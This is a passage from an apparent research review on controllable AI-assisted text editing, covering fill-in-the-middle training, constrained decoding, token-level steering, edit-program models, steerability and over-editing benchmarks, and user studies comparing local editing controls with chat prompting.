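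Their second tool highlights words where the model would have written something else, without changing the document. Alex sees a highlight on "and", finds the suggestion "is", and rewords the sentence. Arnold and Kim evaluated both tools only informally, with themselves and a few others as users. They found the tools useful for trimming and clarifying sentences, but not for larger revisions.

### Filling a gap

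Continuing from an edit replaces the text after it. If a user wants a new middle between two passages that should stay, the model has to take account of the text on the right as well. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(\text{middle} \mid \text{left}, \text{right}) \propto p(\text{middle} \mid \text{left}) \cdot p(\text{right} \mid \text{left}, \text{middle})$$

The first factor measures how well the middle follows from the left, and the second measures how well the right follows from both. Suppose the gap is the delivery day in the manager's email, and the text to its right is "so by Friday they had been in our corridor for two days". The model gives this text a probability of 0.02 after "Wednesday" and 0.001 after any other day. Multiplying the two factors gives 0.002 for "Wednesday" (0.1 × 0.02), 0.0004 for "Monday" and 0.0005 for the remaining days together. Dividing each product by their total gives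 "Wednesday" a probability of 69%, up from 10% when the model had only the text on the left.

A left-to-right model can compute both factors for a middle that is already complete. But it cannot directly sample middles with these probabilities, because the second factor depends on the whole middle and the model must choose the first token before the rest exists. A program can score every candidate for a one-word gap, as in the example, but a ten-token gap with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about $10^{47}$ candidates, which is too many to score.

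Developers can avoid the problem by rearranging the training texts so that the model reads the left part, then the right part, and writes the middle last. *Causal Edit Serialization* (Robinson, 2026) describes this as fill-in-the-middle training. Both parts are then in the prefix, so the model fills the gap by ordinary continuation. It can still write a middle that does not connect to the right part.

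### Conditions that the text must meet

Researchers have also tried to estimate the second factor with a simpler model. Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, did this with a system called Ctrl-G. It handles any condition α that a program can check by reading the text from left to right, such as "contains this phrase", "has 10 to 20 words" or "leads into this passage". At each token, the ideal probabilities are

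$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \alpha) \propto p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \cdot p(\alpha \mid x_t, x_{<t})$$

The first factor comes straight from the language model. The second is the chance that the finished text will meet the condition if the model writes $x_t$ now, and computing it exactly would mean adding up every possible continuation. Ctrl-G estimates it in three steps:

1. The researchers train a hidden Markov model on millions of texts sampled from the language model. In this older kind of model, what comes next depends only on a current hidden state, so a program can add up all the continuations efficiently.
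2. A program turns the condition into a finite automaton, a small set of states with rules for moving between them. For the phrase "gets cold", the automaton starts in state A, moves to B at "gets", and moves from B to C at "cold". A text that ends in C meets the condition.
3. At each token, Ctrl-G multiplies the language model's probabilities by the hidden Markov model's estimate of the chance of ending in C.

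A poor estimate can make the text less natural, but it cannot break the condition, because any token that would make it impossible to meet gets a probability of zero. Some simpler tools only rule out such tokens. When Zhang and colleagues had one of these tools write a sentence ending in "in the park", it attached the phrase to unrelated words, whereas Ctrl-G wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

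To test Ctrl-G for interactive editing, the researchers took 800 story passages and had models either continue a passage or fill a gap in it. In most tasks, the new text had to include one to three given phrases, be a given length, or both. Ctrl-G ran on TULU2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. For gaps, the language model received only the text before the gap as input, and the text after it was included in the condition. Crowd workers rated the quality of the results from 1 to 5 without knowing the conditions. A result counted as satisfactory if it met the conditions and scored above 3.

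| Task and system | Met the conditions | Satisfactory overall |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing, Ctrl-G | 100% | 92% |
| Continuing, GPT-4 | 57% | 56% |
| Filling a gap, Ctrl-G | 100% | 79% |
| Filling a gap, GPT-4 | 36% | 24% |

GPT-4 wrote better continuations, with an average quality of 4.40 against 4.08, but lost overall because it often left out a required phrase or missed the required length. When no phrase or length was required, the two scored about the same at filling gaps (3.79 and 3.77). The comparison is dated, since GPT-4 is several generations old. The guarantee does not depend on the strength of the model, but it covers only conditions that a program can check, such as whether the text contains the word "Wednesday", and not whether it sounds friendlier. The crowd workers only rated texts, so the test does not show whether a writer would find these controls helpful.

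### Steering each token towards earlier documents

Someone who writes the same kind of document every day may want suggestions in the style of the earlier ones. Mao, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Token-Level Steering for LLM Personalized Co-Writing*, present SteerWrite, a method that adjusts the model's probabilities at every token to fit a small collection of documents. Unlike activation steering, it leaves the model's internal state alone. It starts from the probabilities that a model would have if its training had included the collection:

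$$p(y \mid x) \propto p_1(x)\,p_1(y \mid x) + r\,p_2(x)\,p_2(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the text so far and $y$ is the next token. Probabilities marked 1 come from the original training data and those marked 2 from the collection, and $r$ sets how much weight the collection gets overall. Each source counts for more when the text so far resembles it. The existing model supplies $p_1(y \mid x)$. The collection will rarely contain exactly the same text so far, so SteerWrite estimates $p_2(y \mid x)$ from similar passages:

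1. Before any writing starts, it runs the model over the collection and stores the model's internal state at every token, together with the token that came next.
2. During writing, it ranks the stored states by their similarity to the current one and gives weight only to the closest, for example the top 0.1%.
3. It averages these weights with those from the previous token, moved along by one position. If it has been following a particular passage, it therefore tends to go on to that passage's next word.
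4. It adds up the weights for each possible next token, combines the result with the model's own probabilities and picks the most probable token.

The researchers ran the tests without human participants, using Python programs, Chinese court judgments and two sets of hospital documents (reports on patients with high blood pressure and ultrasound reports). They used half of each set as the collection and the other half for testing. About every ten tokens in a test document, the model wrote the next 40 characters (80 for code), and a program calculated how many keystrokes this would have saved someone typing the real document.

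With Qwen3-4B, a model of 4 billion parameters, steering raised the share of keystrokes saved from 24% to 75% for code, from 27% to 50% for the blood-pressure reports and from 14% to 43% for the ultrasound reports. It made less difference for court judgments, where steering a 1.7-billion-parameter model saved 64.8% of keystrokes and just putting similar passages from the collection into the prompt saved 63.5%.

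Mao and colleagues found that the saving fell as each continuation got longer when they tested their smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) on the ultrasound reports.

| Characters per continuation | Keystrokes saved without steering | Keystrokes saved with steering |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.9% | 43.8% |
| 40 | 3.7% | 35.3% |
| 80 | −0.7% | 27.4% |
| 120 | −3.8% | 23.4% |

A negative figure means deleting the unusable text would take more keystrokes than the suggestion saved. Shorter suggestions let the writer correct the model before errors build on each other. But it takes six 20-character suggestions to cover 120 characters, and the measure doesn't include the time spent reading them or the interruption.

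Keystroke counts are also a poor measure of whether the text is true. In one of the paper's examples, the real report described a patient who slept badly and had trouble falling asleep. The steered model wrote that the patient slept badly and snored. Most of the characters match, so the suggestion scores well, but a doctor who accepted it without reading it carefully would record a false symptom. Borrowing phrases from other patients' reports makes this kind of error easy to make and hard to spot.

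### Models that write edits

A model can also write only the edit and leave the rest of the text alone. In *Reviser*, Diab (2026) trained models to control a cursor. At each step, the model chooses to insert a token, move the cursor, delete the token to the cursor's left, or stop, and ordinary software carries out the action. To correct the office email, the model would move the cursor to the end of "Monday", delete the word, insert "Wednesday" and stop.

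Diab compared the cursor model with a rewriter of the same size, which had trained on the same examples but wrote out the whole revised text. On 1,712 short editing tasks, the cursor model needed a third as many steps. It also scored higher on a measure that rewards adding, deleting and keeping the right words, by 7.2 points at 100 million parameters and 4.5 at 300 million. This lead came from tasks that asked for more neutral wording, where the rewriter changed words it should have kept. On those tasks, returning the text unchanged would have scored higher than either model. The rewriter was better at correcting grammar and more often left correct text alone. The cursor model needed fewer steps partly because it barely changed most of the texts it was supposed to paraphrase.

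Another version of Reviser learned to delete its own mistakes while writing. When Diab inserted a repeat of the previous token, the model deleted it with a probability of at least 0.85. For a wrong but plausible token, the probability was only 0.05, barely above the 0.04 for a correct one. A model like this would probably leave "Monday" in the manager's email, because the word is wrong but plausible. Both model sizes are tiny by current standards, and Diab used other language models as judges instead of people.

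Robinson keeps the original text in the prefix and has the model write a short edit program after it. Each edit specifies an operation (insert, delete, replace, copy or move), a position in the original and any new words. To correct "She walk to school", the model writes "replace", points to "walk" and writes "walks". Software then applies the program and copies the rest of the text exactly.

Robinson damaged passages and had models restore them by writing editing programs. The largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, wrote a program that the software could apply 90.5% of the time, but it recovered the exact original only 5.3% of the time. Giving it the correct positions raised this only to 7.3%, so choosing the words was a bigger obstacle than finding where to edit. After further training on grammar, the model changed 1,137 of 5,000 sentences. GPT-5 Mini judged that 619 of the changes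 improved the sentence and 382 made it worse.

After a correction, software normally changes the text and the model reprocesses everything from the first changed word, which takes longer the earlier the edit is. With an edit program, the model can instead keep the uncorrected text in its prefix, process the correction after it and continue without reprocessing the earlier text. This only works if what the model writes next reflects the correction.

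Robinson tested this on 540 documents by damaging the opening of each, adding a correct edit program and measuring the probability the model then assigned to the document's next 128 tokens. Compared with an empty program, the correct one raised the log-probability by an average of 0.021 nats per token, which makes the original continuation about 15 times as probable over 128 tokens. But a sham program, which made the same kind of edit without repairing the damage, produced about 70% of the per-token gain, so only about 30% depended on the correction being right.

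## Automated tests: whether models change only what they were asked to change

The office manager might ask for a more formal email and get one that is also longer and has a different deadline. Checking only formality would miss these side effects. A test has to measure several properties before and after the change, or compare the revision with one that changes no more than necessary. Most of these tests need no human participants because programs can measure the properties.

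### Text properties as coordinates

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, treat a text as a point whose coordinates are its measured properties, each on a scale from 0 to 1. They use this to measure steerability, which is how closely a model's output matches a user's goal across several properties at once. Suppose the manager wants the email to be more formal and no longer than before, and gets this:

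| | Formality | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Original email | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| What the manager wants | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| What the model writes | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The steering error is the straight-line distance between the wanted point and the obtained one, here $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.32$. It has two parts. One lies along the line from the original to the goal ($e_\parallel$), and the other is at right angles to that line ($e_\perp$). With $z_0$ for the original, $z^*$ for the goal and $\hat{z}$ for the result, the two scores are

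$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{\|e_\parallel\|}{\|z^* - z_0\|} \qquad \text{side effects} = \frac{\|e_\perp\|}{\|\hat{z} - z_0\|}$$

Miscalibration is the difference between the requested change and the actual change, divided by the requested change. The email's formality rose by 0.3 instead of 0.4, so the score is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. The side-effect score is the unrequested change divided by the total distance the text moved. The email moved 0.3 in formality and 0.3 in length, a straight-line distance of 0.42, so the score is 0.3 / 0.42 = 0.71. *GenCtrl*, the toolkit for estimating controllable sets, scored formality on its own and would have missed the extra length.

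For the main test, Chang and colleagues took 64 passages from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and movie synopses. They used simple formulas to measure each passage's reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. They then drew 32 goals per passage, 2,048 in all, each of which changed three of these properties and kept the fourth fixed. Because they drew the goals evenly, the test included combinations that users seldom request, such as "more formal but shorter". The prompts used plain wording like "make this slightly more formal", and the scoring allowed for the vagueness of "slightly" and "much".

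Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for picking the level of each property at random. GPT-4.1 did slightly better, at 0.429. Llama's median side-effect score was 0.718, close to the 0.71 in the email example, so a typical rewrite moved about as far off the requested line as along it. Larger and newer models were better at making the right amount of change, but their side effects were hardly smaller.

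The side-effect score also rises when a model makes the requested changes in the wrong proportions. Suppose the manager asks for 0.3 more formality and 0.3 more length, and the model adds 0.6 of formality and no length. The model has changed nothing the manager wanted to keep, but the side-effect score is again 0.71 and miscalibration is zero. Every goal in the main test changed three properties, so its side-effect score of 0.718 reflects both such imbalances and changes to the property that should have stayed fixed.

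Requests that mentioned reading difficulty but not formality give more direct evidence of unwanted change. When Llama-3.3-70B made texts harder to read, it tended to make them more formal too. Difficult texts are often formal, but a text can score high on one measure and not the other, because the difficulty formula uses the length of words and sentences and the formality formula uses parts of speech. The model also did worse when asked to move the two properties in opposite directions, as in "harder to read but less formal" (median error 0.535), than when asked to move them in the same direction (0.404).

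### Three attempts to reduce the error

Chang and colleagues tried three ways to improve Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model. They first reworded the prompt. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 to 0.444 when they added advice on how to make each change and dropped the instruction to change nothing else. Side effects remained severe with every wording they tried.

The model also wrote several versions, and a program kept the one closest to the goal. With four versions, the median error was 0.404, lower than any model achieved with a single attempt. Beyond four versions, doubling the number lowered the error by at most 0.031. The model could therefore write texts closer to the goal but rarely did. A writer would find this method hard to copy because the program uses the goal's exact coordinates to choose a version.

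The third method was reinforcement learning, which trains the model on many requests and favours outputs that earn a higher reward. This test covered only reading difficulty and formality, and each request was to change one of them. The table gives average scores.

| Llama-3.1-8B, two properties | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
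| Best of 128 versions, before training | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Reward for low steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Reward for low miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Reward for few side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

A low side-effect score means little by itself, because a model that returned every text unchanged would have no side effects but a miscalibration of 1. Before training, Llama came close to this, and it copied the text word for word in 13.2% of cases. Training on the full steering error ended the copying and produced far more of the requested change, with slightly more side effects. When the reward covered only side effects, the model avoided them but made the requested changes badly.

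The trained model also handled requests for opposite changes about as well as requests for matching ones, mostly because side effects on matching requests grew from 0.216 to 0.322 while those on opposite requests barely fell. It also kept much less of the original wording. The average overlap with the original text, where an exact copy scores 1, dropped from 0.864 to 0.529. As in *GenCtrl*, none of the scores measures meaning.

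### Essays before and after a model revised them

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* does look at meaning, in two studies of essays. In the first, 100 native English speakers in the United States wrote about whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 45 of them to write without a language model and 55 to a group that could use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. They then split the second group into 28 people whose essays were less than 40% written by the model and 27 who had relied on it heavily.

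GPT-4o classified the stance of each essay. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without a model. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them. Light users' ratings and essays resembled those of people without a model.

The study randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how heavily to use it. People with no firm opinion about money and happiness may have been more willing to let the model write, so the study cannot show how much of the neutrality came from the model. It also provides little evidence about narrow requests, since the heavy users had the model generate much of their text.

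The second study used essays for or against self-driving cars that 86 university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT. An expert had commented on each draft, and the student had then revised it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku to compare each model's revision with the student's own.

When the prompt just asked for a revision, the models cut the share of pronouns by 40 to 60% and raised that of adjectives by 57 to 90%. The students typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. To compare meanings, the researchers used an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts' meanings are similar. By this measure, the students' revisions shifted the meaning of their essays a little, in various directions, while all three models shifted it further and in much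 the same direction.

The paper also reports large shifts when models made "minimal" edits. But the prompt for that condition, printed in the appendix, was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count". A model could follow this prompt by rewriting every sentence, so the result is not evidence that models ignore requests for small changes.

The prompt "Revise this essay for grammar" is a better test, and it produced much smaller shifts. Without expert comments, GPT-5-mini moved the essays by 0.051 on one measure of meaning, compared with 0.240 under the "minimal" prompt. For Gemini, the figures were 0.039 and 0.347. The expert comments also covered claims, evidence and reasoning, so they conflicted with a request to fix only grammar. On a second measure of meaning, GPT-5-mini's grammar edits moved the essays by 0.042 with the comments and 0.013 without them.

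Even when the average shift is small, an edit can change a writer's claim. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". In a grammar edit, Claude removed "perhaps" and added that the country would not be ready until it could implement the cars efficiently. Neither change was needed to correct the grammar. Asking only for grammar edits greatly reduces how much a model changes, but does not limit the changes to grammar.

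### Drafts that may need no correction

An editor should also be able to leave a good draft alone. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026) told six open models to edit translations "if necessary". The models came from the Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Gemma 4 families and had up to 32 billion parameters. They received professionals' first translations of 960 English passages into 54 languages. Human editors had already corrected these translations, but the models were given the uncorrected versions.

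The human editors changed 52.2% of the translations that passed an automatic quality check. (Before that check, the average across languages was 42.8%.) The models changed 87 to 99%, depending on the model and the type of text. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B changed all 4,673 passages of transcribed speech, while the human editors changed about two thirds of such passages.

Changing a good translation does not always make it worse. On an automatic error score that runs from 0 (best) to 25, the professionals' first translations averaged 3.02. The larger Gemma model's edits lowered the average to 2.76 with reasoning and 2.90 without. The Qwen and OLMo models made the translations worse, with averages between 3.26 and 5.73. These scores measure closeness to the version that the human editors approved, so they may penalize good wording that differs from it.

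Marmonier and colleagues also found that human editors were more likely to change literal translations, whereas the models were more likely to change free ones. These differences are statistically significant because the sample is huge, but the correlations (0.03 for the human editors and between −0.07 and −0.11 for the models) are too weak to predict whether an editor or model will change a particular sentence.

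Stronger models can also change too much. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) tested models on faulty programs for which the researchers knew the smallest possible repair. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on its "High" setting, produced a working program on the first attempt 82.3% of the time. But it changed more than four times as much code beyond the smallest repair as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which also had a high success rate. Over-editing is therefore not necessary for a correct repair. Code is an unusually clear case because researchers can test whether a repair works and compare it with the smallest correct one, whereas an essay has no smallest correct revision.

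### Patches compared with rewriting

One way to limit changes is to have the model return only the words it wants to replace, as InkSync does. Shi and Li (2026), in *MemMend*, tested this on short answers to questions about long records of past conversations, using the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Their system revises an answer as follows:

1. A simple program picks the answers most likely to need work, such as lists, long answers and replies that the information is missing.
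2. The model reads each of these with the original records and either keeps it or proposes one to three replacements. Each replacement gives the exact words to remove, the new words and the place in the records that supports them.
3. The program checks that the words to remove occur exactly once in the answer and that the replacements do not overlap. For some types of correction, it also limits how many new words the model may add.
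4. If the proposal fails these checks, the model gets one more try. If that fails too, the answer stays as it was.

In one case, the patch changed "Nature" to "Sunsets" and touched nothing else.

To isolate the effect of patching, Shi and Li had the model both patch and completely rewrite the same 886 answers, out of a set of 1,986. Compared with rewriting, patching raised the overlap with the reference answers by an average of 0.82 points on a 100-point scale. Another model judged the answers for accuracy, relevance and completeness, and found no clear difference. When patching, the model was also told to make the smallest repair and was subject to the limits on new words, so the small gain may not come from the patch format alone.

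A further test on 451 questions suggests that choosing which answers to edit protected correct answers more than patching did. When the model revised every answer freely, it repaired three wrong answers and damaged 34 right ones. When it patched only the 57 answers that the program picked, it repaired three and damaged none. But full rewriting with the same selection rule did almost as well, with 184 correct answers against 186 for patching.

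Patches can also be too restrictive. On 200 questions about a different set of dialogues, answers revised freely over three rounds received a judged score of 51.5, compared with 46.8 for patched answers, largely because the patched answers left out more needed information. Shi and Li conclude that exact replacements are too rigid when an answer needs reorganizing. A patch can pass every check and still be wrong, because the program checks that the cited record exists but not that it supports the new words.

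### Twenty edits in a row

Laban and colleagues found that damage adds up over successive edits. Their test, DELEGATE-52, uses 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes and music notation. A program can't easily judge an arbitrary edit, so they paired each instruction with its reverse. In one pair, the model splits an organization's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. The model makes the second edit in a new session. If it does both edits correctly, the result matches the original document.

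For each field, a program compares the content of the returned document with the original's. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but writing 200 g as 0.2 kg does not. The table shows the average percentage score for four of the 19 models tested.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
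| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |

A model may return a document almost perfectly several times and then lose 10 to 30 points or more in one pair of edits. These sudden failures account for about 80% of the total loss, although the averages make the decline look steady. By the twentieth edit, at least one had occurred in 55% of GPT-5.4's runs and 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Finding nothing wrong in the first few edits therefore gives a writer little assurance about the next one. Damage from better models may also be harder to notice, because the strongest models mostly altered content, while weaker ones mostly deleted it, which can leave a visible gap.

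Scores were lower on longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on those of about 10,000. Laban and colleagues also gave four models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, which would have let them change one part of a document without writing out the rest. All four did worse with the tools. GPT-5.4, for example, fell from 71.5 to 68.3. The models still often wrote out the files themselves instead of making local edits, which limits how much the tools can help.

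The tasks were demanding and nobody corrected the document between steps, so these results do not show what a writer would lose by asking for small changes and checking each one. Tasks that reorganized a whole document, such as splitting or sorting it into categories, caused more damage than local ones. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the work as a controlled evaluation of how well models preserve information. Scores are also improving quickly, from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4 in 16 months.

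### What locking the rest of the text prevents

Software can guarantee that an edit leaves the rest of a document unchanged by locking the text outside the selected span, which an instruction in the prompt can't do. If a user selects 25 words of a 1,000-word report, the edit can change at most 2.5% of the original words.

Selecting a span also avoids an ambiguity in patches. When the model specifies the words to replace, the program has to find them, and "Monday" might occur in both the subject line and the body of an email. Shi and Li's program therefore rejects words that occur more than once.

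Suppose the manager has already corrected the day, and the email now reads: "The supplier delivered your team's laptops on Wednesday. You have left them blocking our corridor ever since. Please collect them by Friday." The manager then selects the second sentence and asks for a warmer version.

| Possible side effect | Does locking prevent it? |
|---|---|
| "Wednesday" in the first sentence changes back to "Monday" | Yes |
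| "By Friday" becomes "whenever suits you" | Yes |
| The new sentence no longer mentions the corridor | No |
| The new sentence offers to store the laptops for another month | No |
| The new sentence is warmer but three times as long | No |
| The new sentence also asks for collection by Friday, which the third sentence then repeats | No |

Locking limits where side effects can occur but does not make the model more precise within the selection. A model that tends to make text more formal when making it harder to read can do the same to a single selected sentence. A small selection also does not guarantee a small change in meaning. The last sentence of the student's essay on self-driving cars held its conclusion. If the student had selected only that sentence and asked for a grammar check, Claude could have made the same changes.

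The repeated deadline in the last row of the table is a different kind of problem, because each sentence is fine on its own. The third sentence is locked, so the model cannot remove the repetition there, and the manager has to notice it and delete one of the two requests. Extending the selection to the third sentence would let the model fix the repetition, but the model could then change "by Friday" again.

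## Laboratory studies: local controls compared with chat prompting

Locking the rest of a document limits where an edit can do damage, but this does not show whether people work better by selecting text than by describing the change in a chat. To test that, researchers have built editors with local controls and had the same people do similar tasks in the editor and in a chat window. Five such studies used the same model for both interfaces and varied which one participants used first, so neither the model nor the order can explain the differences they found. But each editor adds several features at once, so it is hard to tell which ones helped.

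### Selecting the words to change

*DirectGPT* (Masson, Malacria and colleagues, 2023) tested an interface in which the user selects one or more passages and types an instruction such as "synonym". The program sends the model the selected words and the full text with a blank in their place, and asks it to rewrite only the selection. It then replaces the selection with the model's reply, so the rest of the text cannot change. Each instruction also becomes a toolbar button. Someone who has replaced "ran" with "sprinted" can click "synonym" and select the next overused word without typing anything.

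Twelve people took part, all of whom had used ChatGPT and had some programming experience. They edited extracts of about 250 words from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and *Frankenstein*, short JavaScript functions and simple drawings. In the extracts, they had to replace five words with synonyms, add description to two passages, summarize two passages and put the whole text into the future tense. For comparison, they did similar tasks in a replica of ChatGPT. Both interfaces used OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, and each task had a three-minute limit.

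| Average per task | DirectGPT | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 56 seconds | 1 minute 57 seconds |
| Prompts | 1.90 | 3.67 |
| Words per prompt | 5.8 | 20.0 |
| Tasks that ran into the time limit | 8% | 35% |
| Participant's own rating of closeness to the goal (1–5) | 4.84 | 3.89 |

Excluding the model's response time, the averages were 47 and 93 seconds, so most of the time saved was in people's own work. Eight of the twelve participants addressed the chatbot as they would a person, with thanks, encouragement and questions, but none of the eight did this in DirectGPT.

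DirectGPT's advantage over the chat seems to have depended on how hard it was to describe in words which part of the text to change. For the literary extracts, participants rated their results 1.58 points closer to the goal with DirectGPT. For code, the difference was 0.10 and may well be due to chance. One participant could refer to "the first inner for loop", while another hated having to identify words in a long text by paragraph, sentence and occurrence. If this explanation is right, selecting text should help less in the office manager's email, where "the second sentence" is clear enough, than in a ten-page report.

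Gpt-3.5-turbo is very weak by current standards, and a better model would misunderstand fewer chat prompts. To estimate how much of the problem would remain, one of the researchers reread the prompts and marked those that were too unclear even for a person, such as a request to replace a word that occurred twice. In 42% of the tasks, there was at least one such prompt. This is one person's judgement, and a current chatbot might ask which word the user meant, but the user would then have to describe its location in words again.

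The DirectGPT study also gave participants no way to retype a word by hand, which might have been the quickest way to replace "ran" with "sprinted". It compares two ways of instructing a model and does not show that either is faster than typing.

*Textoshop* (Masson, Kim and Chevalier, 2024) borrows further controls from drawing software. A user can drag the edge of a selected passage to lengthen or shorten it, or drop one passage onto another to combine them. Subtracting "it's raining today" from "she wears her coat because of the wet weather" leaves "she wears her coat". A tone picker, modelled on a colour picker, has scales from 0 to 10 for formality, sentiment and complexity, which gives 11³ = 1,331 possible tones.

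GPT-4o, the model behind Textoshop, was unreliable when asked to change a text by a given number of words. The resizing control compensates by splitting the selection into sentences, requesting eight versions of each with slightly different target lengths, and keeping the combination closest to the length the user sets by dragging the edge of the text. Three sentences with eight versions each give 512 combinations. Chang and colleagues tried the same best-of-several method.

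Some of Textoshop's tools deliberately change words outside the selection. If the user makes "She" plural in "She was tired of sitting on her own", the program also changes the verb and "her own". Limiting the edit to the selection would have left "They was tired". However, the user has to look for changes elsewhere in the text, which some participants found hard. The program marked changes with an animation that lasted about a second, and one person said it vanished before they could take it in. Three others worked around this by keeping all the model's changes on a separate layer, which they could hide to get their original text back.

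Twelve people compared Textoshop with an ordinary text editor that had a replica of ChatGPT beside it. They rated their success at 4.6 out of 5 with Textoshop and 3.9 with the ordinary editor, and usability at 90 and 69 out of 100. But Masson and colleagues had designed the four tasks to involve as many of Textoshop's features as possible, and showed participants a short video of the relevant feature before each task. In one task, participants answered customers using an email template. Textoshop already had the parts of the template on layers that participants could show or hide, whereas in the ordinary editor they had to copy and paste them. The study is good evidence that people can understand and use controls taken from drawing software, which is mainly what the researchers wanted to know, but much weaker evidence that these controls would help with writing tasks in general.

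### Turning a phrase into a slider

A writer who selects where a change should go may also want to specify how large it should be. One participant in a later study had asked a chatbot for a shorter text, hoping for half the length, and got a fifth. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents Malleable Prompting, a technique that lets users turn phrases of their own prompt into controls. (This is not the Zhang who developed Ctrl-G.) In "Write a friendly email to a colleague in two paragraphs", the word "friendly" can become a slider, "a colleague" a menu of recipients and "two paragraphs" a counter.

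Menus and counters simply replace words in the prompt. A slider changes the model's token probabilities. At each position, the program computes how much the phrase $a$ raises or lowers the probability of each possible token $x_i$:

$$F_a(x_i) = \log \frac{p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, P_0, a)}{p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, P_0)}$$

Here $P_0$ is the basic request without the adjustable phrases. The program multiplies this effect by the slider's value $\lambda_a$ and adds it to the log-probability that the model would otherwise give the token:

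$$\log p_\lambda(x_i \mid x_{<i}) = \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, P_{\text{sub}}) + \sum_a \lambda_a F_a(x_i)$$

$P_{\text{sub}}$ is the request with the choices from menus and counters filled in, and the sum covers all sliders and on/off switches. The resulting probabilities must then be rescaled to add up to 1. With a single slider and no menus or counters, a value of 0 removes the phrase's effect, 1 gives the effect it would have in an ordinary prompt, and higher values, up to the maximum of 3, exaggerate it.

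Suppose that adding "friendly" to the prompt doubles the probability that an email begins with "Hi", halves the probability of "Dear" and does not change the probabilities of other openings. At a value of 2, the program applies the doubling and halving twice before rescaling the probabilities, and at 3 it applies them three times.

| First word | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
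| Hi | 20% | 40% | 62% | 78% |
| Dear | 40% | 20% | 8% | 2% |
| Anything else | 40% | 40% | 31% | 20% |

The method needs the model's full list of token probabilities, so Zhang and colleagues used an open model, Qwen3-8B. It also takes more computation, because for every token the program runs the model once for each slider or switch and twice more for the two versions of the request.

The first experiment compared the method with a simpler one that states the strength in the prompt, as in "formality: 2/7". Another model rated how strongly each output showed the property, on a scale from 1 to 7. With perfect calibration, raising the requested strength by one step would raise the rating by one point. The average increase was 0.58 points when the program changed the probabilities and 0.31 when the number was in the prompt. When the request covered three properties at once, the increases fell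 to 0.43 and 0.26.

The new method performed poorly on some attributes despite its average. For "friendly", the rating rose by 0.10 points per step with the new method and 0.34 with a number in the prompt. For "warmth", the figures were 0.25 and 0.40. On this evidence, the office manager would do better to put the number in the prompt. The test used values of λ from −10 to 10, but the finished slider runs from 0 to 3, so the test does not show how well calibrated the slider is.

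The interface is also meant to show how a slider affects the text. Clicking on "friendly" highlights in green the words that the slider made more likely and in red the words that it made less likely. When the researchers changed the slider's value, the probability of highlighted words moved in the predicted direction 81% of the time. For words highlighted in red, the figure was only 58%, so the red highlights are unreliable.

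Twelve people who used language models every day then tried to reproduce target texts. In one task, they wrote an informal email to a colleague about a schedule change, revised it into a formal, persuasive version with bullet points for a manager, and finally turned it into an apology to a client. In the other task, they explained what a language model is to three different audiences. Each person did one task with Malleable Prompting and the other by chat, and could not edit the text by hand in either.

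A rater checked each text against four criteria, such as the right audience and tone, without knowing which interface had produced it, and a second rater reviewed the scores. Texts written with Malleable Prompting met an average of 3.61 criteria, compared with 3.31 for those written with the chat. The difference is small but statistically significant (p = .036). This was the only one of the five studies in which anyone but the participants judged the finished texts.

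The result does not show that the sliders gave finer control, because texts were judged only on whether they met each criterion. A text was counted as formal or not, for example, and nobody scored how formal it was. The sliders also may not have caused the improvement. Malleable Prompting can expand a short prompt by adding likely preferences, and participants used this feature for 22 of the 24 first prompts they sent in the study. A chat window with the same feature might have done as well.

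Participants made 86% of their adjustments with the sliders. Eleven of the twelve preferred the new interface for writing where style mattered, but eight preferred plain prompting for simple, well-defined tasks. One participant had to push a slider to its maximum to see what it did before they could make sense of the positions in between.

### Sliders found in the model's own drafts

Malleable Prompting starts from a phrase that the user or the program has put into the prompt. *DimSteer* presents sliders before anyone has named a style, and finds them in the model's own output:

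1. The program has the model write 30 drafts from the same prompt.
2. It records the model's internal state while the model writes each draft. A language model passes every token through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. DimSteer takes the lists from layer 21 and averages them over the draft, so that each draft becomes a single point in a space with many dimensions.
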